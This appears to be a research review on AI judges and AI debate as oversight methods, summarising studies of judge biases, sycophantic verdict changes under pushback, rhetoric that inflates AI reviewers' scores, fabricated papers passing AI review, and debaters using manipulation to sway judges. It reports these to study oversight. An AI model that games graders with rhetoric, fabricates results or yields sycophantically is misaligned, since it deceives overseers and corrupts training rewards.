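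How strong a bias appears can also depend on how researchers measure it. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of questions. They measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with artificially expanded versions of the same answers. Three judges clearly preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. These results could both be right, because a correlation across ordinary answers mixes the effect of length with everything else that differs between long and short answers, while comparing an answer with its expanded version isolates the effect of the filler.

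Bias toward one answer position also varies widely among models from the same company. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 percent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time it saw the same prompt, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have missed the bias.

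### When a cue tips the verdict

Lukassen and colleagues found support for the second prediction, that style matters most where the substance is hard to check. They tested eight typed decision models, most of them adapted language models. This new kind of AI judge returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Across most of the tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30 percent of the verdicts to which a model had assigned a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9.

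Adding an emotional tone or a citation to the better answer was an exception, because it reversed even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

A cue can also move the probability without changing the verdict. In a typical model, changes of order, tone, citation or claimed popularity did this on about a fifth of the prompts, counting only shifts of more than 0.10. Checking only the verdicts would miss these shifts, but they would affect a model trained with the probability as its reward.

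### Pushback after the verdict

A judge may also face someone who disputes its decision. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was unsafe, whether a statement was toxic or whether an AI had written a text. After the first verdict, the researchers challenged the judge for up to ten turns. They used four kinds of scripted challenge: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to an expert, and a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In another version, a second AI wrote each challenge in response to what the judge had just said.

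The researchers report that judges changed 25 to 71 percent of their verdicts under scripted pressure and 62 to 91 percent against the AI persuader. Each range spans the different tasks, and each figure is an average over the nine judges. The first range matches only the most effective script, the invented reviewers, on tasks with two possible verdicts. Averages for the milder scripts ran from 2 to 47 percent. Repeating or trivially altering the prompt changed only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, so most of the changes came from the pressure.

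The invented reviewers are a fairly pure case of a misleading cue, because the judge gets no information about the item except that others supposedly disagree. The AI persuader is harder to interpret because it could offer real arguments as well as pressure, and a good judge should sometimes change its verdict in response to a new argument.

However, most changes of verdict were for the worse. On questions with a known right answer, 56 to 63 percent of the changes under scripted pressure were away from that answer, as were 70 percent of the changes against the AI persuader. If a judge changed 70 verdicts in 100 and 70 percent of those changes were away from the right answer, it would lose 49 correct verdicts and gain 21, so its accuracy would fall by 28 percentage points.

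These figures are consistent with judges that yield about equally often whether their first verdict was right or wrong, so they don't show that false arguments persuade the judges more easily than true ones. Each challenge argued against the judge's first verdict, whatever it was. If 65 percent of a judge's first verdicts are right and it reverses some at random, about 65 percent of the reversals will be wrong.

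Verdicts were least stable on items where the nine judges initially disagreed. Among the tasks, detecting AI-written text had the least stable verdicts, perhaps because judges can only infer the author from style. Both patterns fit the second prediction. The researchers deliberately chose difficult items, which raised the rates for scripted pressure. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, those rates were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the rate against the AI persuader was almost the same.

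The invented reviewers in *Jagged Judges* had far more effect than the claimed majorities that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Those majorities changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 among the 2026 judges. The two studies used different models and items, but they also introduced the claim at different times. Lukassen and colleagues put it in the original prompt, before the judge had decided. In *Jagged Judges*, the other party raised it as an objection during a conversation, where developers train chat models to be agreeable. A debate judge normally rules once, after both sides have finished, so it would not face this kind of pressure unless the losing side could appeal.

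### Two advocates before an AI judge

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied a setting closer to debate, with an advocate on each side. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer. Four AI models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner. Some of these judges were the same model with different reasoning settings.

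Each advocate argued both sides of the cases, so each would win about half the time before a judge that decided purely on the law and the facts. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as the departure from 50 percent. On average, the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The range was 63 to 91 percent when the best advocate faced the worst.

A better advocate may win by finding a better legal point or by presenting the same point more attractively. To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them catch up. The stronger advocates' advantage shrank with 14 of the 20 judges, but the reduction was not statistically significant for any of them.

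In another test, an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but took only 51 to 68 percent of the wins. Legal content therefore seems to matter, though better access to it made only a small difference.

Another test compared cases from different countries. AI models probably know more American than Irish law, so a judge that responds to legal content should tell good arguments from bad ones more easily in American cases. Persuadability was higher in the American cases than in the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the variation between countries was significant in only 13. Each country had only five cases, so the particular disputes could also explain the difference.

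The summary had only a small effect, but rhetoric may not explain the rest. A strong model can identify the main arguments without help, and it may also choose more relevant facts or reason more rigorously. Suttle and Lillis never varied an argument's wording while keeping its content fixed, so they could not measure the effect of style directly.

A judge that is hard to persuade is not always a good judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill, but it changed its verdict 58 percent of the time when the order of the arguments was reversed, seemingly because it couldn't tell them apart. Even the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11 percent of its verdicts when the order was reversed, probably because these were close cases.

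Hearing both sides also seems to protect some judges from sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, because with two opposing advocates there is no single user to please. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw its own earlier verdict followed by an argument for the other side, it switched 55 percent of the time. When it read the same kind of one-sided argument without its earlier verdict, it switched only 11 percent of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy.

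### AI reviewers of research papers

Researchers can vary style more precisely when they study AI reviewers, because one AI can rewrite a whole paper and another can review both versions. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 120 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They changed each of six aspects of the writing in opposite directions and had five AI models score the rewritten papers.

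How authors presented their evidence affected scores most. Emphasising favourable comparisons more raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and emphasising them less lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary and sentence structure made almost no difference. A stricter reviewing prompt lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

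The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the methods, results and meaning, but they could reorganise the text and change tables and captions. Emphasising a comparison may also make it easier to find. Some of the effect could therefore come from clearer communication, as with the economics papers that Feld and colleagues had professionally edited.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 ICLR papers in more and less confident language, and in English typical of native or non-native speakers, without adding grammatical errors. AI reviewers consistently gave better reviews to the more confident versions. Native-sounding English had a much smaller effect, which varied between models.

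The less confident versions contained 13.6 hedging words, such as "may", per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The reviewers may therefore have been marking down excessive caution more than rewarding confidence. Hedging can also change what a paper claims, since "the method improves accuracy" is a stronger claim than "the method may improve accuracy".

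An AI reviewer might also favour prose that resembles its own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI rewriting of 60 papers raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude reviewers, which the authors interpret as GPT favouring its own kind of writing. But GPT reviewers could also be more sensitive to polish from any source. The rewriting sometimes changed the content too, by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support.

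Polished papers can also report false results. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an AI write papers about experiments that never took place, using tactics such as exaggerated gains, selective comparisons and a professional finish. Three OpenAI models from 2025 reviewed them. The researchers set an acceptance threshold so that the reviewers would accept real papers at about the conference's rate, roughly 32 percent. At that threshold, the reviewers accepted 67 percent of the papers with exaggerated gains and 44 percent of those that relied on a professional finish. At a slightly lower threshold, they accepted 82 percent of the papers with exaggerated gains.

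Reviewers often accepted papers they had reason to doubt. o3 raised concerns about integrity more often than the other two models, yet it gave passing scores to 26 to 52 percent of the papers it had questioned, depending on the tactic. Jiang and colleagues then explicitly asked the reviewers to check for fabrication in a mixture of real and fabricated papers. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the share they accepted also rose, from 28 to 44 percent.

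Presentation explains only part of these acceptances. A paper that reports extraordinary results would deserve acceptance if the results were real, and a reviewer who sees only the text cannot repeat the experiments. Jiang and colleagues also did not test fabricated papers without any of the tactics, so the 44 percent does not show how much the professional finish helped. The reviewers' failure to act on their doubts is clearer evidence of poor judgment, because they had already noticed a problem.

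### People and AI on the same task

Human reviewers might have accepted many of the same papers, but Jiang and colleagues did not ask any to review them. The Meta researchers also did not test how often people give in to the same pushback.

The existing direct comparisons are older or small. Lukassen and colleagues cite two. Saito and colleagues (2023) found that LLM judges favoured longer answers more than people did, and Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM judges and people. Both studies predate the judges that penalise padding and invented citations.

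Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of the advocates' arguments in each of 180 pairs would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may have been responding to features that the graduates did not value. However, the graduates are a weak standard for comparison because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, which is little better than chance.

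Separate experiments suggest that AI judges are less swayed than people by some presentation cues but not others. The conference reviewers Goldberg and colleagues tested gave higher ratings to padded reviews, while the AI judges of 2026 marked padded answers down. Editing raised economists' ratings of papers by 0.4 points out of 10, close to the 0.45 points by which AI rewriting raised AI reviewers' ratings. These comparisons are rough because the texts, the changes made to them and the scoring all differed.

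A group of people may have an advantage over a group of AI judges, because grant reviewers often disagree, while AI judges tend to change their verdicts on the same items. Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompts most likely to change the 2026 LLM judges' verdicts were also most likely to change the typed decision models' verdicts, with a correlation of 0.95. When they rewrote answers in an emotional tone, differences between prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in which LLM verdicts changed. A panel of different AI models would therefore repeat many of the same reactions. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same rewrites could show whether those reactions are shared errors or reasonable responses to worse answers.

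## Do judges reach the truth more often when two AIs argue?

Debate usually helps when the debaters can show the judge evidence the judge would not otherwise see. When the judge can already see the whole task, results are mixed, and some AI judges do worse after a debate than before it.

How much debate seems to help also depends on the comparison. Most researchers compare it with consultancy, which is easy to beat because a judge who always trusts the AI will be right only half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, so is a judge who always agrees with it, and debate is only worth using if it does better than that.

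### Questions about a text the judge hasn't read

In the earliest experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write debates of one or two turns about difficult reading-comprehension questions, for judges who had not read the full text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

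In an experiment with science-fiction stories, Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and used experienced debaters, mostly from a university debate team. Software marked genuine quotations so that the judges could trust them. The human judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 46 percent of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

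Stronger AI debaters did better a few months later. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story and the same check on quotations, with GPT-4 Turbo arguing both sides. The judges were people and AI models, and neither could read the story:

| What the judge had | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
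| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

GPT-4 Turbo was right 92.5 percent of the time when it could read the story, so the debates conveyed much, but not all, of the missing information.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when debaters become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. They compared 20 debaters of varying strength in a tournament, then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The debaters that won more often in the tournament also led the judge to the right answer more often in these debates. More persuasive consultants, however, led to lower judge accuracy.

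Kenton and colleagues extended these tests to nine tasks, with AI judges only. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest also did better with debate than when answering alone, although judges who could read the article themselves did better still. On the other six tasks, debate gave a small benefit or none over answering alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate.

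They also let the AI choose its own side. Judges in open consultancy agreed with the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, where an opponent challenged the AI's choice, judges caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. On the tasks with a hidden article, where the AI chose correctly 88 percent of the time, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in debate.

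### Claims that people already have opinions about

Judges have no prior opinion about an obscure story, but many people have one about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants accepted the scientific consensus on the pandemic, and half were sceptical of it.

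Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds about whether a claim was true. They had reference sources to cite, while the judges saw only the arguments and citations and could ask questions. The results cover 448 of these debates and 448 consultancies by the same model, and the judges gave a verdict before and after each one:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
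| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both among judges who accepted the consensus and among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report that accuracy in the first group was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but half of that gap arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13).

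When a single advocate, called a consultant, argued against a judge's correct first verdict, the judge abandoned it 51 percent of the time. Judges still responded somewhat to the truth, abandoning an incorrect verdict 75 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer.

The debaters used little emotional rhetoric. Two AI models classified the debaters' persuasion strategies and found that the debaters mostly pointed to conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. The results are therefore weak evidence of how judges would cope with a debater who relied on emotional rhetoric.

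When GPT-4o judged the debates, it was right 69.8 percent of the time, about as often as the human judges. Its accuracy was 77.3 percent when its prompt described a participant's background and beliefs, and 78.5 percent when the debaters were also given that description. The debaters therefore did not mislead the judge more often when they could tailor their arguments to it, although nobody had trained them to exploit what they knew.

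### When the overseer knows the AI's answer

People who oversee an AI will often know its answer, and they may trust it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. They saw its answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

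The list did not improve accuracy. Participants with it were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave. Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

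Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right, so some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, and research turns up a contradiction for 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Confidence should rise to 80 percent after a search that finds no contradiction and fall to 33 percent after one that does. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66 percent. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests they read too much into not finding a contradiction, or missed contradictions that were there.

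Unlike this experiment, a smaller preliminary one included debate. Its 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75 percent of the time by itself. People who could only chat with it were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also read a one-turn debate were right 73 percent. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading model.

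### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Debate has since beaten open consultancy with some AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. One AI, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker AI then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the solution, so the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

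Elasky and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones. If 90 percent of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 90 percent accurate but score only 47 out of 100 on macro-F1.

They also examined how often judges checked the solution for themselves before reaching a correct verdict, and did not just summarise what the debaters had claimed. The table shows the gain from adding a critic and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking:

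| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Checking without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

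In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. For example, the critic might supply an input that made a program fail, and the judge would work through it. The other two critics were no better than their judges, and those judges checked less once they had a critic.

A critic's delivery can matter more when the judge only summarises, because the judge then has little besides the critic's word to go on. If the judge works through a counterexample, it has less reason to care how confidently the critic presented it.

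Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The pairs that gained were also the most capable ones, and the same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone. The gain for the largest Qwen pair shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt.

Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer incorrect solutions. This matters for training because approving an incorrect solution rewards the model for producing it. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing. A single independent critique may therefore be as useful to a judge as a full debate, at least on tasks like these.

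### Facts that the judge cannot look up

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or only funded research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

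Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges had no source text and no tool to verify quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. In total, 507 people took part in five experiments. Three of these had people judge alone:

| Protocol | People | Accuracy before → after | Average confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
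| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

The 16-point gain in the first row is the only statistically significant change in accuracy (p = 0.028). Consultancy increased people's confidence the most but did not make them more accurate.

Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of debate against consultancy for their human judges, and the evidence from their figures is mixed. Accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so the difference could easily be chance. Comparing how much accuracy changed in each group gives a p-value of about 0.03, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and part of its rise may be a recovery from an unlucky start.

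Debate also didn't fully overcome mistaken beliefs. Before reading anything, participants said which of two general claims they believed, for example about whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Those who were wrong about the general claim improved from 20 to 44 percent correct on the specific statements, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Those who were right about it improved from 62 to 70 percent.

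Debate's effect varied among the AI judges, which were weaker models than the debaters. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy did not change significantly for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash. All three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72 to 48 percent.

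Most of these models already knew many of the facts, so they had little to learn from debate. The researchers therefore also prompted the judges to hold a true or false general belief. With these prompts, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent and GPT-4o's from 54 to 61 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it was given. But the researchers also told judges to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled two conflicting instructions.

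The gap in ability between debaters and judge may also matter. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is large enough for the debaters to add something but small enough for the judge to follow them. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern among their AI judges. Human judges don't fully fit this pattern, because they still improved even though Carro's team assumes the gap was large for them too.

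### Panels of judges

After collecting their data, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of panels before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

These 19-point gains measure how much debate improved the panels' verdicts, not how much voting helped. In the three experiments that supplied the panel members, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate, so voting added roughly four to seven points.

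Discussing the debate did not help people further. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after), though their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, people discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides, and their accuracy rose by three points, which was not statistically significant.

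Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. This result largely follows from the design, so it gives little support to the prediction that adding judges who share a bias won't help. The researchers gave most members a false belief in half of the panels and a true one in the other half. If the judges mostly kept those beliefs, a majority vote would be right about half the time, no matter how many judges took part.

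In discussions among panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outnumbered often gave in. Those who had the correct answer abandoned it 26 percent of the time, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 18 percent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in mixed panels, whose seven judges came from a pool of five models, but lowered it from 51 to 48 percent in panels of seven copies of the same model. The mixed judges also had different personas, such as a religion or a political affiliation, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. The researchers did not test voting with mixed panels.

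### Why persuasive debaters can lead judges to the truth

Optimising a debater to win makes it search for better arguments. Whether this helps judges reach the truth depends on which side has the best arguments to find.

Suppose that each side considers *n* possible arguments and presents the strongest, and that the judge picks the side with the stronger argument. Arguments for the true answer vary evenly in strength from 0 to 10. If the judge can check quotations, the false side cannot invent evidence, so its arguments might reach only 8. The true side then wins with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ ÷ 2. If the false side can invent whatever it needs, its best possible argument might be as strong as the true side's, or stronger:

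| Arguments considered by each side | False side reaches 8 | False side reaches 10 | False side reaches 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 42% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 24% |
| 16 | 99% | 50% | 3% |

The same increase in persuasiveness makes the judge almost always right in one case and almost always wrong in another.

Khan and colleagues found evidence that checkable quotations help judges reach the truth. Their AI judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations, so they were persuasive partly because their evidence was better. A consultant who quotes selectively has no opponent to supply the missing context, which may be why more persuasive consultants misled the judge more often.

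The models' training may also have helped. Developers train chat models to be honest, and Khan's team found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model without that tendency might find stronger arguments for false answers.

Persuasiveness and accuracy are less closely linked when debaters have nothing to quote. On the tasks without a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues found no clear sign that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Khan's team expected debate in other fields to need checkable evidence too, such as experimental data in physics.

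The judges in Carro's experiment had to take such evidence on trust. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater named Concorde and gave the years when it entered service and when the United States banned supersonic flights. The other debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The details supported the truth in this case, but a debater who invented an aircraft and a date could have sounded just as well informed.

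### What accuracy leaves out

We can't tell from any of these accuracy figures whether delivery affected the verdicts. Suppose one judge is right in 80 percent of debates regardless of style, while another is right in 95 percent when the honest side is more eloquent and 65 percent when the dishonest side is. If each side is more eloquent half the time, both judges average 80 percent, but improving its style would help a dishonest debater a great deal with the second judge and not at all with the first.

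Researchers also remove some differences in style before the judge sees a debate. Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments because their AI judge preferred longer ones even when they were worse. To tell the two judges apart, researchers would have to change the rhetoric while keeping the evidence the same, as Liu and colleagues did.

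## Can rhetoric still decide a debate when the other side can answer?

Rhetoric can still change verdicts when both sides get to speak. In the most direct test so far, Liu and colleagues at Brown University changed how one side of a debate argued, and that side gained an average of 8.6 percentage points of the vote. But the other side could not respond to the rhetoric used against it, so the test doesn't show how much of that gain a good reply could have undone.

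### Moving the advantage to the other side

On the project page *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu asks whether the winner changes if the same advantage moves from one side to the other.

The debates concerned four short detective stories with known solutions, including one about the theft of a diamond necklace at a cocktail party. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each spoke three times, first to recount facts that favoured its case, then to make the accusation, and finally to rebut the other side. Both debaters had the full story, but the judges saw only the debate. The researchers told the debaters not to invent evidence.

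For each story, Liu and colleagues generated a plain debate. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four manipulations, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They made two versions for each combination of manipulation and side, so every story had 16 manipulated debates and one plain one. Across all the stories, there were 68 debates.

The researchers recruited judges online and analysed the verdicts of 369 people, who each read one debate. They paid judges a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit. Of the 297 who read a manipulated debate, 59 percent chose the manipulated side. The manipulations appeared equally often on each side, so this figure should have been close to 50 percent if they made no difference. The estimated shift was 8.6 points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2).

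| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Led with one point and returned to it in the rebuttal | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Used one of seven fallacies, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a second reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

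No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one. The four also didn't differ detectably in strength (p = 0.96), so verbosity's larger measured effect is only weak evidence that it sways judges most.

Overall accuracy was about 51 percent in both the plain and the manipulated debates. The manipulations helped the right side about as much as the wrong one. Based on the published totals, roughly 60 percent of judges were correct when the right side had the manipulation, and 43 percent were correct when the wrong side had it.

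### How far to trust the estimate

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six AI judges switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selected for rhetoric that works on AI judges, so the 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of rhetoric that a debater happens to use. They may understate the effect when a debater is trained to win, because training would also select for whatever sways the judge, and over far more attempts.

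This selection also prevents a fair comparison between people and AI, because the researchers discarded every debate in which a model moved away from the manipulated side. In the debates that remained, the six models chose that side 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people.

The estimate is probably also too high because the opponent's speeches weren't changed. Even in the plain debates, the AI writing a rebuttal worked from a fixed summary of the opposing claim and never saw what the opponent said. Nobody objected if one side misrepresented the other's position, or pointed out that the jargon added nothing.

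But a live reply might not have helped much. In debates run by Elasky and colleagues, replies hardly changed how often the AI judges were wrong. Those judges could check the solution, so they may have needed the replies less than someone reading about an unfamiliar crime.

Some of the manipulations changed the substance of the argument as well as its delivery, so the result overstates the effect of presentation alone. In one long-winded version of the necklace debate, a reader sided with the accuser of an innocent colonel and explained that the colonel's baggy suit had large pockets. The verbosity manipulation adds a second reason to the argument, and the pockets were the second reason the researchers had prepared against him. The reader may have responded to the extra evidence rather than the length. Fallacies change the reasoning, although a judge who accepts one is still making the kind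 of mistake that debate is supposed to prevent. Jargon comes closest to changing only the delivery, and its effect could be due to chance.

The judges were ordinary readers from 35 countries, and the researchers expected the task to take about 15 minutes. Trained judges with more time might be harder to sway, so the estimate may be too high for them. But judges who reported more experience judging debates were not reliably more accurate or more resistant to the manipulation.

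The debates were also very hard to judge. If the second prediction is right, the effect would be smaller in debates where the judge can follow and check the evidence.

The estimate is also too low for more capable debaters because each debater in the experiment used only one manipulation, did not invent facts and knew nothing about the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested persuasive language on 14 AI judges of maths solutions and found that combining techniques strengthened the effect. Persuasion also worked when the judge compared two solutions side by side, although neither solution responded to the other.

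The third prediction is that an opponent will reduce the effect of rhetoric without removing it. Liu and colleagues found that some effect remained against an opponent, which supports only the second half of this prediction. They did not test a single advocate using the same rhetoric unopposed, so nobody knows whether the opponent reduced the effect.

Manipulation may have helped only the side that spoke second. In the plain debates, 71 percent of judges chose the side that spoke first. That figure was 67 percent when the first speaker used a manipulation and 50 percent when the second speaker did. The estimate of 8.6 points averages over this difference. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the 71 percent is imprecise, and the apparent imbalance may be due to chance.

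### Noticing the manipulation

After the verdict, the researchers asked the judges whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the judges who read a manipulated debate, 30 percent correctly named the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, while the rest had chosen it 63 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a manipulation may discount it. Another possible explanation is that people were asked about bias after judging the debate, and may have been readier to call a side biased if they had just rejected it. Nearly half of those who read a plain debate, to which the researchers had added no bias, also reported some.

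Naming the manipulated side did not make people more accurate (52 percent correct, compared with 51 percent for the rest). We should expect this when the manipulated side is right half the time, because distrusting a debater for using jargon then hurts as often as it helps.

Each extra point of a judge's confidence on a seven-point scale also went with 19 percent higher odds of having chosen the manipulated side, though this result was only just significant. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) proposes a measure for AI judges that gives more weight to a wrong verdict when the judge is more confident in it.

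Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. In the necklace story, the best clue was a set of dents the thief's heels had left in the bedroom carpet. Of the 34 judges of that story who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. But in the manipulated debates, judges who cited physical evidence still chose the manipulated side 69 percent of the time. A debater can use rhetoric to draw attention to physical evidence as easily as to a motive.

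### Speaking first and speaking last

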